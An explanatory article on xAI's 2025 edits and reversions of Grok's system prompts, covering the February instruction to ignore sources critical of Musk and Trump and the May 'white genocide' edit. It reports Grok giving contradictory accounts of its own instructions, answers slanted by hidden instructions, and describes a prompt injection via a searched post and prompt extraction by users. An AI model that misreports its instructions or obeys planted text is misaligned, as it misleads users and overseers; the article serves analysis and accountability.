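# Grok system-prompt changes and reversions at xAI in 2025

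## How Grok's instructions work and how they are changed

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an American company that Elon Musk founded in March 2023 and ran throughout 2025. It was released in November 2023 and has an app and a website. Unlike ChatGPT and most other rivals, it also has an account on the social network X, formerly Twitter, where it replies in public to anyone who tags it. Those public replies went badly wrong several times during 2025. In May, Grok brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and dogs, and in July it praised Hitler. Both times, xAI traced the fault to the written instructions that Grok receives before each conversation, and undid or rewrote them within days.

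xAI also owned the place where the replies appeared. On 28 March 2025 it acquired X Corp., the operator of X, which Musk had bought in October 2022. From then on a single company held the model, the instructions, the software that fed posts to the model and the network that displayed the answers, so no outside customer or supplier stood between an edit at xAI and the public. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. The firm took the name SpaceXAI that July and since October 2026 has been SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. For the events of 2025 the old name is the right one.

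### Prompts and weights

A system prompt is a set of instructions, written in ordinary prose, that a company places before the user's message to direct a chatbot's behaviour. xAI released several of Grok's prompts in mid-May 2025, and *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025), a post on the Chinese developer site Volcengine, reprinted them in English. The prompt for Grok's X account has fewer than 200 words, most of them in ten short instructions, such as to answer in the language of the question, stay under 750 characters and express uncertainty when unsure. One line reads "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media."

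Editing a prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds to any text. Grok-1, the first Grok model, has 314 billion weights. When xAI released them for free in March 2024, the download was about 318 gigabytes, as the independent AI researcher Simon Willison noted at the time in *14 posts tagged “grok”*.

The model receives the system prompt with each request, so an edit can take effect within minutes, as soon as the new version is saved and the servers load it. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, cofounder of CivAI, a nonprofit that explains AI's abilities and dangers, likewise says that a new system prompt can shift behaviour quickly without a full update. Changing the weights takes longer because it means collecting examples, training the model on them with a large cluster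 of processors, and then checking what else has changed. In its July 2025 account of the Hitler posts, xAI described two rounds of tests for a new model, one on the model alone and another with the X account's prompt and tools attached. The company tested Grok 4.1 on live traffic for two weeks in November 2025 before announcing it. Grok 3 and Grok 4 were released nearly five months apart. A small round of extra training can be much faster than that, but it still takes longer than editing the prompt.

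The effects of a prompt edit are unpredictable. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 research papers that make claims about what such instructions achieve, and the claims conflict. Some report that explicit rules reduce unsafe answers. Others find that some models don't follow the rules, or resolve a conflict between two rules in a way the writer did not intend. Even the choice between "must" and "should" can matter. Someone who can read a prompt therefore still has to test it to learn what it does.

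Factors other than the prompt can also change Grok's answers. In April 2025 testers found that Grok had stopped naming Musk and Donald Trump as major sources of disinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) took this as a sign of other controls, such as further training on the company's servers. That is possible, but Grok also draws on live searches, and a change in the search results could have had the same effect.

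### From a tagged post to a public reply

The most common message to Grok's account in its first six months on X was "@grok is this true?", according to the news site Indicator. For example, a user might claim that a new bridge toll has halved traffic in the centre of their city, and someone might reply with that question.

The model can't check a claim from the question alone, so X's software first fetches the post above the question and, usually, more of the thread. Mei, Wolfe and colleagues collected 41,735 of these exchanges between August and November 2025 for *Grok in the Wild*. They distinguish between the post that tags Grok, the post directly above it, and the post that opened the conversation, which can conflict with one another. Requests for fact-checks are more common deep in a thread, where people may already be arguing.

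The May prompt for the X account is a template, with fixed wording and gaps for software to fill. One gap is for the user's question and another is for "an analysis of the post", which the model is to treat as a preliminary internet search and not as its own beliefs. The search and the drafting of that analysis evidently happen in an earlier step, and this template governs only the final reply.

Software then combines the system prompt, any added instructions, the retrieved posts and search results, and the user's message into the assembled prompt. In the template for Grok's chat assistant, which Volcengine reprinted alongside the other, the line about searching the web disappears if a switch disables search, and the lines about memory appear only for users who have that feature. The template also has a gap labelled "dynamic_prompt", with no indication of what goes into it. The same file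 can therefore produce different instructions for two people. An engineer can also alter the assembled prompt by changing the code that fills or extends the template, without editing the template itself. According to xAI, a code change of that kind caused the July posts.

The model receives all this as one continuous text. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority over the rest of the text, but the training is imperfect. In February 2025 Willison described a trick by an X user, Fabian Stelzer, who posted a nonsense word together with a disguised request for a haiku. Anyone who later used that word in a question to Grok 3 got a haiku. Grok's search had added Stelzer's post to the prompt, as it can with other users' posts, and the model had treated it as an instruction.

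Finally, the model produces its answer and the software posts it publicly in the thread under Grok's name. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025, and over their whole study it answered about 62 percent of such requests. Together these figures imply about 26,000 replies an hour that week. The rate was probably lower in May and July, because xAI opened the feature to all users only in August. Half of the replies had 20 views or fewer after two days. A bad instruction can therefore affect replies in thousands of threads before anyone at xAI has read the first complaint, though few people see most of those replies.

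### What one added line does

In the invented toll example, the search might find a city traffic count showing a fall of 18 percent. Under a plain prompt, Grok might reply, "No. The city's count shows traffic down 18 percent, well short of half." If someone at the company then added the sentence "Treat official statistics as unreliable unless an independent source confirms them" to the prompt, Grok might answer the same question, with the same search results and the same weights, "Unclear. The city reports an 18 percent fall, but the city also collects the toll, and there is no independent count."

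Both answers are fluent and give the figure. A reader who sees only the second can't tell that an instruction produced its doubt. The added sentence will also affect answers on subjects other than tolls, such as vaccines, crime and unemployment, whatever its author intended. It won't affect the answer to a request for a soup recipe, so an editor who tests it on a few harmless questions may conclude that it is safe.

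The New York Times compared xAI's old prompts by applying them to Grok one after another. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives an example. When asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok under the 16 May prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the 6 July prompt, it replied that the data pointed to the left. This kind of test isolates the effect of the prompt well, but it is less reliable for predicting what the X account would have posted on a given day, because it leaves out the thread and anything the live software added.

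### Several products called Grok

Grok always had several prompts, although people speak of "Grok's prompt". The @grok account on X replies publicly when users tag it. The Grok app and website offer private conversations, and a button on X opens a private explanation of a post. The developer interface, or API, lets other companies send text to the model from their own software and write their own system prompts.

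The prompts xAI released in May 2025 differ in content as well as length. Only the bot's prompt contains the line about mainstream authority. In the prompt for the explanation button, xAI asks Grok for "truthful and based insights" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetically blunt) and tells it to challenge mainstream narratives where necessary. In the prompt for DeepSearch, a feature that writes long research answers, xAI asks for key points that are diplomatic and sympathetic to all sides. The general chat prompt has no comparable line on politics or the media and mostly covers features, subscriptions and length.

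Business customers could use a version without xAI's editorial instructions, which the Times called "Unprompted Grok". The Decoder reports that it gave much more neutral answers to the same political questions, close to those of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. A test through the API can therefore miss a fault that is obvious on X. The separation also limits damage. When xAI switched off the bot's replies in July, it said that no other service was affected. A fault in the model's weights would affect every product built on it.

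### Terms for changing a running system

Engineers who run large online services have standard terms for changes and failures that also work well for prompts. A hotfix is a quick change to a running system, made to stop a fault before anyone fully understands its cause. A rollback, or revert, returns all or part of the system to an earlier version that its operators believe to be good. Unlike a hotfix, a rollback doesn't depend on a guess about what is wrong, but it does require a reliable record of what was running before.

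Change control is the set of rules and technical barriers that govern who may alter a running system, what review and tests a change needs first, and how it is recorded. It is meant to prevent cases like the one in February 2025, when an xAI employee changed Grok's system prompt without asking anyone.

An error budget is the total amount of failure, from every cause, that an operator agrees in advance to tolerate over a period, such as a month, before it must act. A rollback threshold is a measured level of bad behaviour, also fixed in advance, at which the operator must undo a particular change. It often applies in the first minutes or hours after the change, and is meant to take the decision away from people who may be tired, fond of the change or afraid of whoever ordered it.

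In an ablation, engineers remove parts of an input one at a time to find which part causes an effect. A post-mortem is an account of an incident's causes, written after it ends. In its July post-mortem, xAI reported that it had used ablations to find three harmful lines.

### The episodes of 2025

- February: An xAI employee adds an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI reverts it after users find it, Fortune (2025) reports.
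- 14 May: Grok starts raising "white genocide" in unrelated threads after what xAI, in a statement quoted in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), calls an "unauthorized modification" of the bot's prompt.
- 15 May: Grok casts doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust.
- 16 May: xAI explains the edit of 14 May and promises to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.
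- 6 July: xAI instructs Grok to presume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, two days after Musk, as PolitiFact recounts, announced a significant improvement.
- 7–8 July: A code update adds old instructions to the bot's prompt for 16 hours; Grok posts antisemitic replies, and xAI disables it on X.
- 9 July: xAI releases Grok 4, which users soon catch searching for Musk's opinions before it answers contested questions.
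- 11 July: xAI tells Grok not to trust secondary sources blindly, and late that night it issues the apology reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).
- 15 July: xAI edits Grok 4's prompts to stop the searches for Musk's views, and brings back an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers.
- November: Around the release of Grok 4.1, users find Grok praising Musk to excess and ranking him above other famous people.

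## February 2025: the instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February 2025. Musk had advertised it as a "maximally truth-seeking" AI, and within days users were posting screenshots in which it turned on him. When they asked who spread the most misinformation on X, it often named Musk. When they asked who deserved the death penalty, it named Trump in some conversations and Musk in others. Staff at xAI dealt with both embarrassments in the same way, by adding a sentence to the prompt. The company stood by one of those sentences and disowned the other.

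### The death-penalty patch

The death-penalty answers came first. A data scientist's post about them went viral, according to Deccan Herald's *Musk's AI chatbot Grok names Tesla CEO, Donald Trump*. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and its head of engineering, called the answers a "really terrible and bad failure". The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that xAI quickly added an instruction to the prompt and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause. Al-Sibai's *Elon Musk’s Grok 3 Was Told to Ignore Sources* reports that Grok, when asked, printed the instruction, which was to answer any question about who deserves to die by saying that an AI is "not allowed to make that choice". The same rule appears in *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), a copy that a user extracted from Grok, dated 21 February.

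This hotfix stopped Grok from naming anyone, whether Trump or a serial killer, but didn't address whatever had led the model to name people. Users could at least see that Grok was declining to answer. The GitHub user phrawzty (2025), in *Grok (x.ai) prompt [2025-04-27]* posted a copy of the prompt from two months later that no longer has the rule. By then xAI may have made its permanent fix or moved the rule to another part of the assembled prompt.

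### The line in the search instructions

On Sunday 23 February an X user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of another sentence in Grok's system prompt: "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Walls wrote in the post, which Latin Times reproduced, that the sentence belonged to the part of the prompt that returns search results. According to eWeek, a user found the instruction by asking Grok who the biggest disinformation spreader on X was and telling it to print all the instructions it followed in answering.

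A chatbot can invent a prompt when a user demands one, so other evidence of the instruction mattered. MacRumors' *Grok AI Caught Hiding 'Misinformation' References to Musk and Trump* (2025) describes screenshots that show the instruction in the reasoning Grok displays before its answer when the "Think" setting is on. Babuschkin confirmed the instruction the same day.

The line told the model to ignore certain articles and posts returned by a search, but the model still had whatever it had learned about Musk in training. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, examined an archived conversation from the time in which Grok replied that it lacked enough current data to name the biggest spreader definitively, but still called Musk "a notable contender". A reader who didn't know about the line would have assumed that there was little evidence, when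 Grok had instructions to discard it.

It is uncertain how long the line was live, because none of Babuschkin's quoted posts gives a starting time. ForkLog's *Grok Labels Elon Musk as Chief Misinformation Spreader* (2025) reports that Grok was still naming Musk on 21 February. If that answer came before the edit, the line lasted about two days at most. The copy of the prompt dated 21 February lacks the line, but it doesn't help with the date because it covers only Grok's general instructions, not the search part.

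Babuschkin announced on 23 February that xAI had reverted the change. Al-Sibai then had Grok print its system prompt and found no instruction to ignore sources. Jones confirmed the removal about a week later and also asked Grok whether it had ever received such an instruction. Grok first denied this, then described the episode as "a blip". Neither answer is good evidence, because Grok can read its current prompt but keeps no record of earlier ones. It may well have picked up the second answer from news coverage.

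### Babuschkin's two accounts

Babuschkin explained the change in replies to angry users. He wrote that an employee had pushed it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". According to eWeek, he also said the employee had acted because of the negative posts on X. Babuschkin added that Musk had not been involved and that the employee would keep their job. Nolan and Jones both asked xAI for comment but had received no answer when they published, so almost everything known about who made the edit, and why, comes from Babuschkin's posts.

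The employee's earlier job at OpenAI drew attention because Musk had co-founded that company and was now feuding with it, but it doesn't explain why the edit reached the live product. Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked in a post quoted by VentureBeat whether people could change Grok's system prompt without review.

Babuschkin's other statements suggest that, at least in principle, employees could not change the prompt without review. He said that code reviewers had missed the change, and The Decoder reports that it got past them before a larger update went live. If so, xAI had a review procedure and the edit went through it undetected. That is a different fault from optional review, which would have let a single employee change what Grok told the public without asking anyone.

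The second version is in some ways more awkward for xAI. The instruction is in plain English and names the company's owner, so a reviewer who read it could hardly have misunderstood it. "Missed" could mean that the reviewer skimmed the line while checking a large batch of code, or that they read it and saw nothing wrong with it.

Both accounts can be true. An employee can fail to ask a manager whether an idea is good and still send the edit through the normal queue, where a colleague approves it. "Confirmation" would then mean a conversation rather than a formal sign-off. This reading fits all of Babuschkin's statements and implies that xAI had code review in February but no reliable step for judging how a new sentence would affect Grok's answers. It would also make Nolan's phrase "rogue employee" too strong, since the edit went through the company's own procedure. xAI announced stricter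 review of prompt changes only in May, after another edit that it called unauthorized.

The employee may have been following an example from the same week, when colleagues responded to an embarrassing answer by adding a sentence to the system prompt, with the head of engineering's public approval. That sentence, about the death penalty, made Grok openly refuse to answer, whereas the line about Musk and Trump changed the evidence Grok used for answers that still looked complete.

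### An open prompt with a rule against showing it

Babuschkin presented the discovery as evidence that the system was working as it should. "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason", he wrote, because users should be able to see what xAI asks Grok to do. He had a point, since users found the line within days of Grok 3's release and xAI removed it on the day the screenshots spread. If the company had blocked requests for the prompt, the line could have stayed much longer.

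But "not protecting" the prompt did not mean publishing it. xAI had no public collection of prompts until May, so in February a user who suspected a problem had to ask Grok for its instructions and hope that the answer was accurate. The copy of the prompt dated 21 February even contained a rule that Grok must never reveal or discuss its instructions in any way. According to The Decoder, when users pointed out the contradiction, Babuschkin replied that the rule only kept Grok from including parts of the prompt in ordinary answers.

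The later wording gives Babuschkin's explanation some support. In phrawzty's copy from April, Grok is told not to mention its instructions "unless the user explicitly asks for them", which is what the February rule should have said if he was right. Willison noted in July 2025, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, that Babuschkin's post about not protecting prompts had been deleted, though a screenshot survives.

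### Softer answers after the revert

If the line had been the only thing holding Grok back, removing it should have restored the old answers. The Decoder later wrote that this did not happen, and that Grok's answers to the same questions remained softened or qualified. Tests by several outlets give a more uneven picture:

- November 2024: An earlier version of Grok names Musk as a spreader of misinformation, but adds that the term is somewhat subjective and depends on the reader's ideology, Fortune (2024) reports.
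- 23 February 2025: Grok answers the question about the biggest disinformation spreader with two words, "Elon Musk", and TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* replicates the result.
- 24 February: TheWrap asks again and gets six paragraphs, which mention Musk but conclude that nobody agrees on a single culprit. In Nolan's test, published that morning, Grok says that Musk amplifies disinformation but is "not the top dog".
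- 3 March: Jones reports that Grok now answers "Elon Musk" without qualification.
- 26 March: The @grok bot calls Musk a "top misinformation spreader" in a public thread, according to Mediaite's *Grok Reveals Elon Musk Has ‘Tried Tweaking My Responses’*; the date comes from IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbot Grok Just Labelled Elon Musk A 'Top Misinformation Spreader'*.
- 13 April: Grok 2 and Grok 3 both tell The Decoder that identifying the largest source is difficult and inconclusive.

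Blunt answers were back by early March and still appearing three weeks later, so the caution in April looks like a new change rather than a lasting effect of the February instruction. The tests also used different products and wording, and Grok's answers varied a lot on their own. TheWrap saw the answer go from two words to six paragraphs overnight, with no known edit in between. Grok's explanation that it had "recalibrated" is not evidence, because a model will produce a plausible reason for whatever a user points out. Its claim in March that xAI had tried to tweak its responses is not evidence either, for the same reason and because the February story had spread widely on X by then and Grok could have been repeating it.

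The Decoder's April test provided better evidence than a single screenshot. The journalist rephrased the question, asked follow-ups and tried two models, and Grok still gave the cautious answer. Grok also questioned the definition of misinformation and suggested that the label may only mean a claim departs from a "mainstream narrative", an argument The Decoder linked to Musk's own rhetoric. On climate change, it said the threat level depends on "perspective and priorities".

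Still, this evidence came from one journalist using the live product, with no count of attempts and no record of whether search was on. Grok's answers on climate and Trump's treatment of democratic institutions were more cautious than those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, but that comparison doesn't show whether Grok had become more cautious than before. The caution also didn't extend to every subject, as Grok 3's answer on Ukraine still included the statement that Trump's rhetoric "risks legitimizing disinformation".

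xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The surviving copies agree, as far as they go. Neither phrawzty's text nor a looser summary from 23 April, also titled *Grok 3 System Prompt* (2025), mentions Musk or Trump. But neither includes the search instructions, which is where the February line had been. A new sentence there, or in text that software adds later, would not show up in either copy.

Retraining is another possible explanation. Jones cites a late February 2025 Business Insider investigation, based on internal documents and interviews with employees, that described xAI training Grok towards right-wing beliefs and away from "woke" ideology. Later research shows that Grok models can have a slant of this general kind. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and scored how favourable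 each answer was. xAI scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means that a company's models treat its own scandals like any other company's, and 1 means that they are entirely favourable to their maker and entirely unfavourable to the other companies.

That result is solid but only loosely connected to April 2025, because the study covers models available in 2026 and company scandals in general. It also found the same kind of bias in models from DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Finke and Casper leave open whether any developer intended it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) similarly found that Grok's answers on abortion changed considerably between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, but that outsiders cannot observe whether xAI intended the change.

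In the April test, Grok 2's answers had become cautious as well as Grok 3's, which counts against retraining as the cause. The two models have different weights, so xAI would have had to retrain both, including one that it had already replaced. A simpler explanation is something that both models used, such as an instruction in the search step or the search results. The February episode had produced many articles about this question, some of them quoting Grok's hedged replies. Search results that included those articles might well have led both models to describe the matter as disputed, even if xAI had changed nothing.

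The Decoder's test can't separate these causes. That would require asking the question many times with search off, and then again with a fixed set of search results.

The Decoder suspected both extra training and an adjustment to the probabilities from which the model picks its next word, but offered no direct evidence for either. When someone called on xAI to be more open about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point," but neither confirmed nor ruled out that xAI was using any.

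## 14 May 2025: the unauthorized modification

Less than three months after xAI removed the February line, someone edited the prompt of the @grok bot on X. For several hours, Grok answered questions about baseball, television and dogs with remarks about "white genocide", a far-right claim that white South Africans, especially farmers, are the targets of an extermination campaign. The claim is unfounded. Nolan and Smith (2025) point out in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’* that police data suggest farm attacks affect all racial groups and that the usual motive is theft. The claim was in the news that week because the Trump administration had just flown in a first group of white South Africans as refugees.

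In Pacific time, events ran as follows:

- Wednesday 14 May, about 3:15 a.m.: Someone changes the bot's prompt, according to xAI.
- Wednesday afternoon: Users notice the off-topic replies. The broadcaster CNBC reproduces them from several accounts, according to NBC DFW's *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it ‘appears that I was instructed'* (2025).
- Later on Wednesday: The replies stop within a few hours, and someone deletes many of them, Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports.
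- Thursday 15 May, morning: Grok tells CNBC that it "wasn't programmed" to promote such theories.
- Thursday, hour unknown: Grok casts doubt on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust.
- Thursday evening: xAI blames an "unauthorized modification" and makes three promises.

The statement was online less than 43 hours after the edit, by 9:50 p.m., the time on Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It was already 16 May in Europe, so some accounts give that date.

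The edit's duration is less certain. By noon on the US East Coast, almost six hours had passed since the edit. Newsday (2025) dates the fixes to Wednesday, which would mean the edit was live for less than 21 hours. xAI gave no end time, and its statement, as reproduced by VentureBeat, doesn't mention undoing the edit. Bloomberg Law and The Decoder both report that xAI reversed it, and the change in Grok's answers supports their reports.

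### Replies about HBO, the Pope and a dog show

One user asked how many times HBO had changed its name. Grok answered that it had done so twice since 2020, then immediately began discussing farm attacks and "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song whose title refers to white farmers. Another user asked Grok to explain a peace message from Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok advised "build a base with your squad to outlast others", then turned to the song in the same paragraph. Nolan and Smith quote both replies at length.

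Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok herself by posting a photo she had taken at the Westminster Kennel Club dog show with the stock question "is this true?" According to Newsday, Grok's reply began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial." Her photo contained no claim to check, so the topic must have come from elsewhere in the assembled prompt or from the model itself.

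Most of the surviving replies don't endorse the claim outright. In the baseball reply that 404 Media prints in full, Grok gives a player's statistics, calls the genocide claims "debated" and adds that, according to official data, the farm murders result from broader crime. In the HBO reply, it says it is sceptical of "both narratives". These replies presented a debunked theory as an open question to people who had asked about something else.

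The number of such replies is unknown. NBC News found more than 20, according to The Daily Beast, but that is probably an undercount because replies were deleted. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports that Grok deleted the posts itself, but when a user asked, Grok could only guess that X's moderation policies were responsible. Much of the remaining evidence is screenshots, and Landymore could not verify all of them in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants*.

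### The instruction that users extracted

Outsiders suspected a prompt edit before xAI confirmed one. The investor Paul Graham wrote that it looked like "the sort of buggy behavior you get from a recently applied patch". Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that changing the model's weights would have been subtler, affecting only relevant questions, but would have taken much longer.

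Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech raised a comparison that weakens the second half of Guzdial's argument. In 2024 Anthropic made a version of its chatbot Claude that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in unrelated conversations, by amplifying the model's internal representation of the bridge rather than editing its prompt. Riedl also noted that a botched round of extra training can make a model apply a new pattern everywhere. On Thursday xAI named the prompt as the cause.

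Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor and New York Times columnist, got Grok to print what it called a verbatim instruction from its system prompt. The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* (2025) reproduces the text. According to this text, Grok was to "accept the narrative of ‘white genocide’ in South Africa as real" and to reflect this in its answers "even if the query is unrelated". Grok was also to acknowledge that the issue is complex, call for more primary data, remain sceptical of mainstream narratives that dismiss the claim, and not condone violence.

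Tufekci theorized that whoever wrote the instruction meant it only for questions about racial violence in South Africa, but worded its first four words, "When responding to queries", so badly that it covered every question. Golbeck also thought someone had made a mistake that triggered the answer far too often. But if the words "even if the query is unrelated" are genuine, the writer deliberately asked for off-topic replies. If Grok invented those words, they are the kind of explanation a model would produce for the behaviour users were complaining about.

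Tufekci herself warned that Grok might have made up the instruction, and it could search X and the news for material. Its replies to CNBC cited users' posts and press reports about its behaviour as suggesting "a deliberate adjustment in my programming or training data". They gave Musk's influence as the likely source, based on his public statements. Anyone reading X that afternoon could have reached the same conclusion without seeing the prompt.

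Grok's explanations also contradicted one another. Its answer to Fortune was that its creators had "explicitly directed" it to accept the narrative, but its answer to CNBC on Thursday morning was that it had no such programming. If xAI had already restored the old prompt when Fortune asked, Grok no longer had access to the instruction it described.

Grok's replies to users who had not asked about its instructions are better evidence. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Faces Backlash Over White Genocide Claims* (Thompson, 2025) describes a thread about a congressional hearing in which a user asked whether Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, spreads misinformation. Grok wrote a noncommittal paragraph about Kennedy and then added, "I’m instructed to accept white genocide as real." It used nearly the same words in reply to a user who had only asked, in coarser language, whether we are all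 doomed. A model seems unlikely to repeat that in unrelated threads unless something in its input caused it to. The gist of Tufekci's text is therefore probably right, though the wording remains unconfirmed.

Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, argued that xAI had put the instruction in an earlier step, in which another model searches the web and X and passes a "Post Analysis" to the model that writes the reply. Grok had mentioned such an analysis several times. On this theory, Grok's own system prompt contained nothing about South Africa, and Grok had pieced together the "verbatim" text from the evidence available to it.

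xAI's template has a placeholder for a post analysis, which shows that a step of this kind existed. xAI said that someone had changed "the Grok response bot's prompt", which more naturally means the prompt for the final reply, but the company may have used the phrase loosely. The difference matters to anyone relying on published prompts, because the final template alone would not show an instruction in the earlier step.

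### What xAI admitted and promised

xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day. Its post on Thursday evening was its first public comment, according to CNBC Africa, and a short one. The company admitted that the edit had directed Grok "to provide a specific response on a political topic", in violation of its policies and "core values", and that the edit had "circumvented" the existing code review for prompt changes.

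Babuschkin had said the employee behind the February edit acted without asking anyone for confirmation, which left it unclear whether that edit went through review. According to the May statement, however, someone bypassed review to make that month's edit, so more careful reviewers would not have stopped it.

xAI did not publish the text of the edit, and the words "South Africa" don't appear in the statement. Nor did the company explain how the edit got past review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI also left out what had happened to the people involved.

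xAI's statement did not name anyone or say directly that an employee was responsible. The closest it came was a promise to stop "xAI employees" from making such changes. Newsday nevertheless attributes the edit to an employee, and Calcalist to a "disgruntled" one. VentureBeat quotes a joking reply in which Grok told a user who had asked about its punishment that a "rogue employee" had tweaked its prompts. Grok had no access to xAI's personnel records, so its reply is not evidence of who made the edit.

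The company made three promises:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, starting immediately, so that the public could review every change and comment on it.
- It would add "additional checks and measures" so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

xAI published the prompts on GitHub that same Thursday but left out the version from the morning of 14 May, so nobody could compare it with the published one. Users could also propose changes there, and NZCity reports that developers nearly accepted one that would have restored the "white genocide" instruction. xAI never specified the new checks, and they did not prevent a worse failure in July. The wording of its promise about monitoring implies that xAI already had automated systems checking Grok's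 answers. If so, those systems did not stop Grok from posting about South Africa under a photo of a show dog.

### The Holocaust reply of 15 May

On Thursday a user asked Grok, "How many Jews did Hitler kill?" Grok replied that historical records, "often cited by mainstream sources", put the figure at around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", because people can distort such numbers for political ends. It also condemned the genocide "unequivocally". Futurism (2025) pointed out that there is abundant primary evidence, because the Nazis kept meticulous records and Germany preserved them. The US State Department counts gross minimization of the death toll as Holocaust denial. Two months later, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), a letter from members of Congress, cited that definition against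 xAI.

Grok's explanations were again inconsistent. *Grok says it’s ‘skeptical’ about Holocaust death toll, then blames ‘programming error’* (2025) quotes a Friday post in which Grok attributed the reply to an error on 14 May. Futurism quotes another reply in which Grok defended the answer as "nuanced, not skeptical", although it had used the word "skeptical" itself.

Sources disagree on whether xAI itself ever explained the Holocaust reply. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that the company attributed it to the earlier edit, whereas The Decoder reported on 19 May that xAI had not clarified the matter. The Decoder is probably right, since the explanation that circulated in the press came from Grok's posts and would have been easy to mistake for a company statement.

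There is a fair case that the edit caused the Holocaust reply. Both the instruction Tufekci extracted and the reply combine a call for more primary data with scepticism of mainstream narratives. The Decoder suggested that Grok had applied the instruction about South Africa to another subject, probably without anyone intending it.

But the prompt that xAI restored would explain the reply almost as well. Newsday found that the lines on GitHub that Thursday included "You are extremely skeptical" and an instruction not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A model that follows those lines literally might well produce something like the Holocaust reply, even without the 14 May edit, when it gets a question whose usual answer comes from mainstream authority.

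The South Africa replies had stopped on Wednesday, and CNBC was getting ordinary answers by Thursday morning. If xAI had finished the revert by then, Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust while running the version the company considered good, and the rollback had removed the most conspicuous symptom but left a milder form of the fault. If the revert was partial or reached some servers late, the edit could still have caused the Holocaust reply. Determining which happened would require knowing the hour of the revert and of the reply, and xAI disclosed neither.

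The Independent found that by Sunday Grok was giving the six million figure and citing "extensive historical evidence". If the sceptical lines were still in the prompt, this suggests that the edit was the cause, but only weakly, because Grok's answers vary from one attempt to the next and xAI had strong reason to patch this one quickly.

A more informative test would have been to repeat the question many times under the published prompt, with and without Tufekci's text. If Grok had often expressed doubt without her text, that would have suggested that the restored prompt was the cause. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

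### Musk or a member of staff

Many people assumed that Musk was behind the edit, because he grew up in South Africa, he had claimed for months that white farmers there were victims of genocide, and Grok had just contradicted him. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reports that on 13 May Musk shared a video of a road lined with white crosses, each supposedly for a murdered white farmer, and commented "So many crosses". Users asked Grok whether this was true. It answered that the crosses were a memorial to murdered farmers of any race, and the next morning someone edited the prompt.

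The edit was made in the middle of the night in California, but that doesn't rule out Musk's involvement, because he was travelling in the Gulf with Trump, and in Qatar it was 1:15 in the afternoon. There was also a precedent for him intervening personally. In 2023, according to a Platformer report that Gizmodo cites, Musk flew to Twitter's headquarters to demand changes to its algorithm after a Super Bowl post by President Biden drew three times as many views as his own. Gizmodo concedes that it has no proof Musk was involved in the Grok edit, and that staff may have seen Grok correct him and tried to tilt it in his favour without being asked.

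xAI's account deserves a hearing too. The company disowned the edit publicly, gave a time for it and admitted a hole in its own procedures, which was embarrassing for a firm that sells "truth-seeking". An owner who wanted a new instruction in the prompt would not normally need to get round his own reviewers. And the result did nothing for Musk's cause: it drew mockery, including from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the sloppiness looks more like one person working in haste than a considered order. VentureBeat left open a botched experiment, and also a disgruntled employee making a statement, which would turn the motive round completely.

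xAI's statement and the suspicion that Musk was involved conflict less than the argument at the time suggested. "Unauthorized" means that the edit lacked the approval xAI's rules required. The word doesn't establish whether the person who made the edit was following a request from Musk, guessing what he would like, or acting against his wishes. Both accounts would be consistent with an employee skipping review because Musk had asked for something fast.

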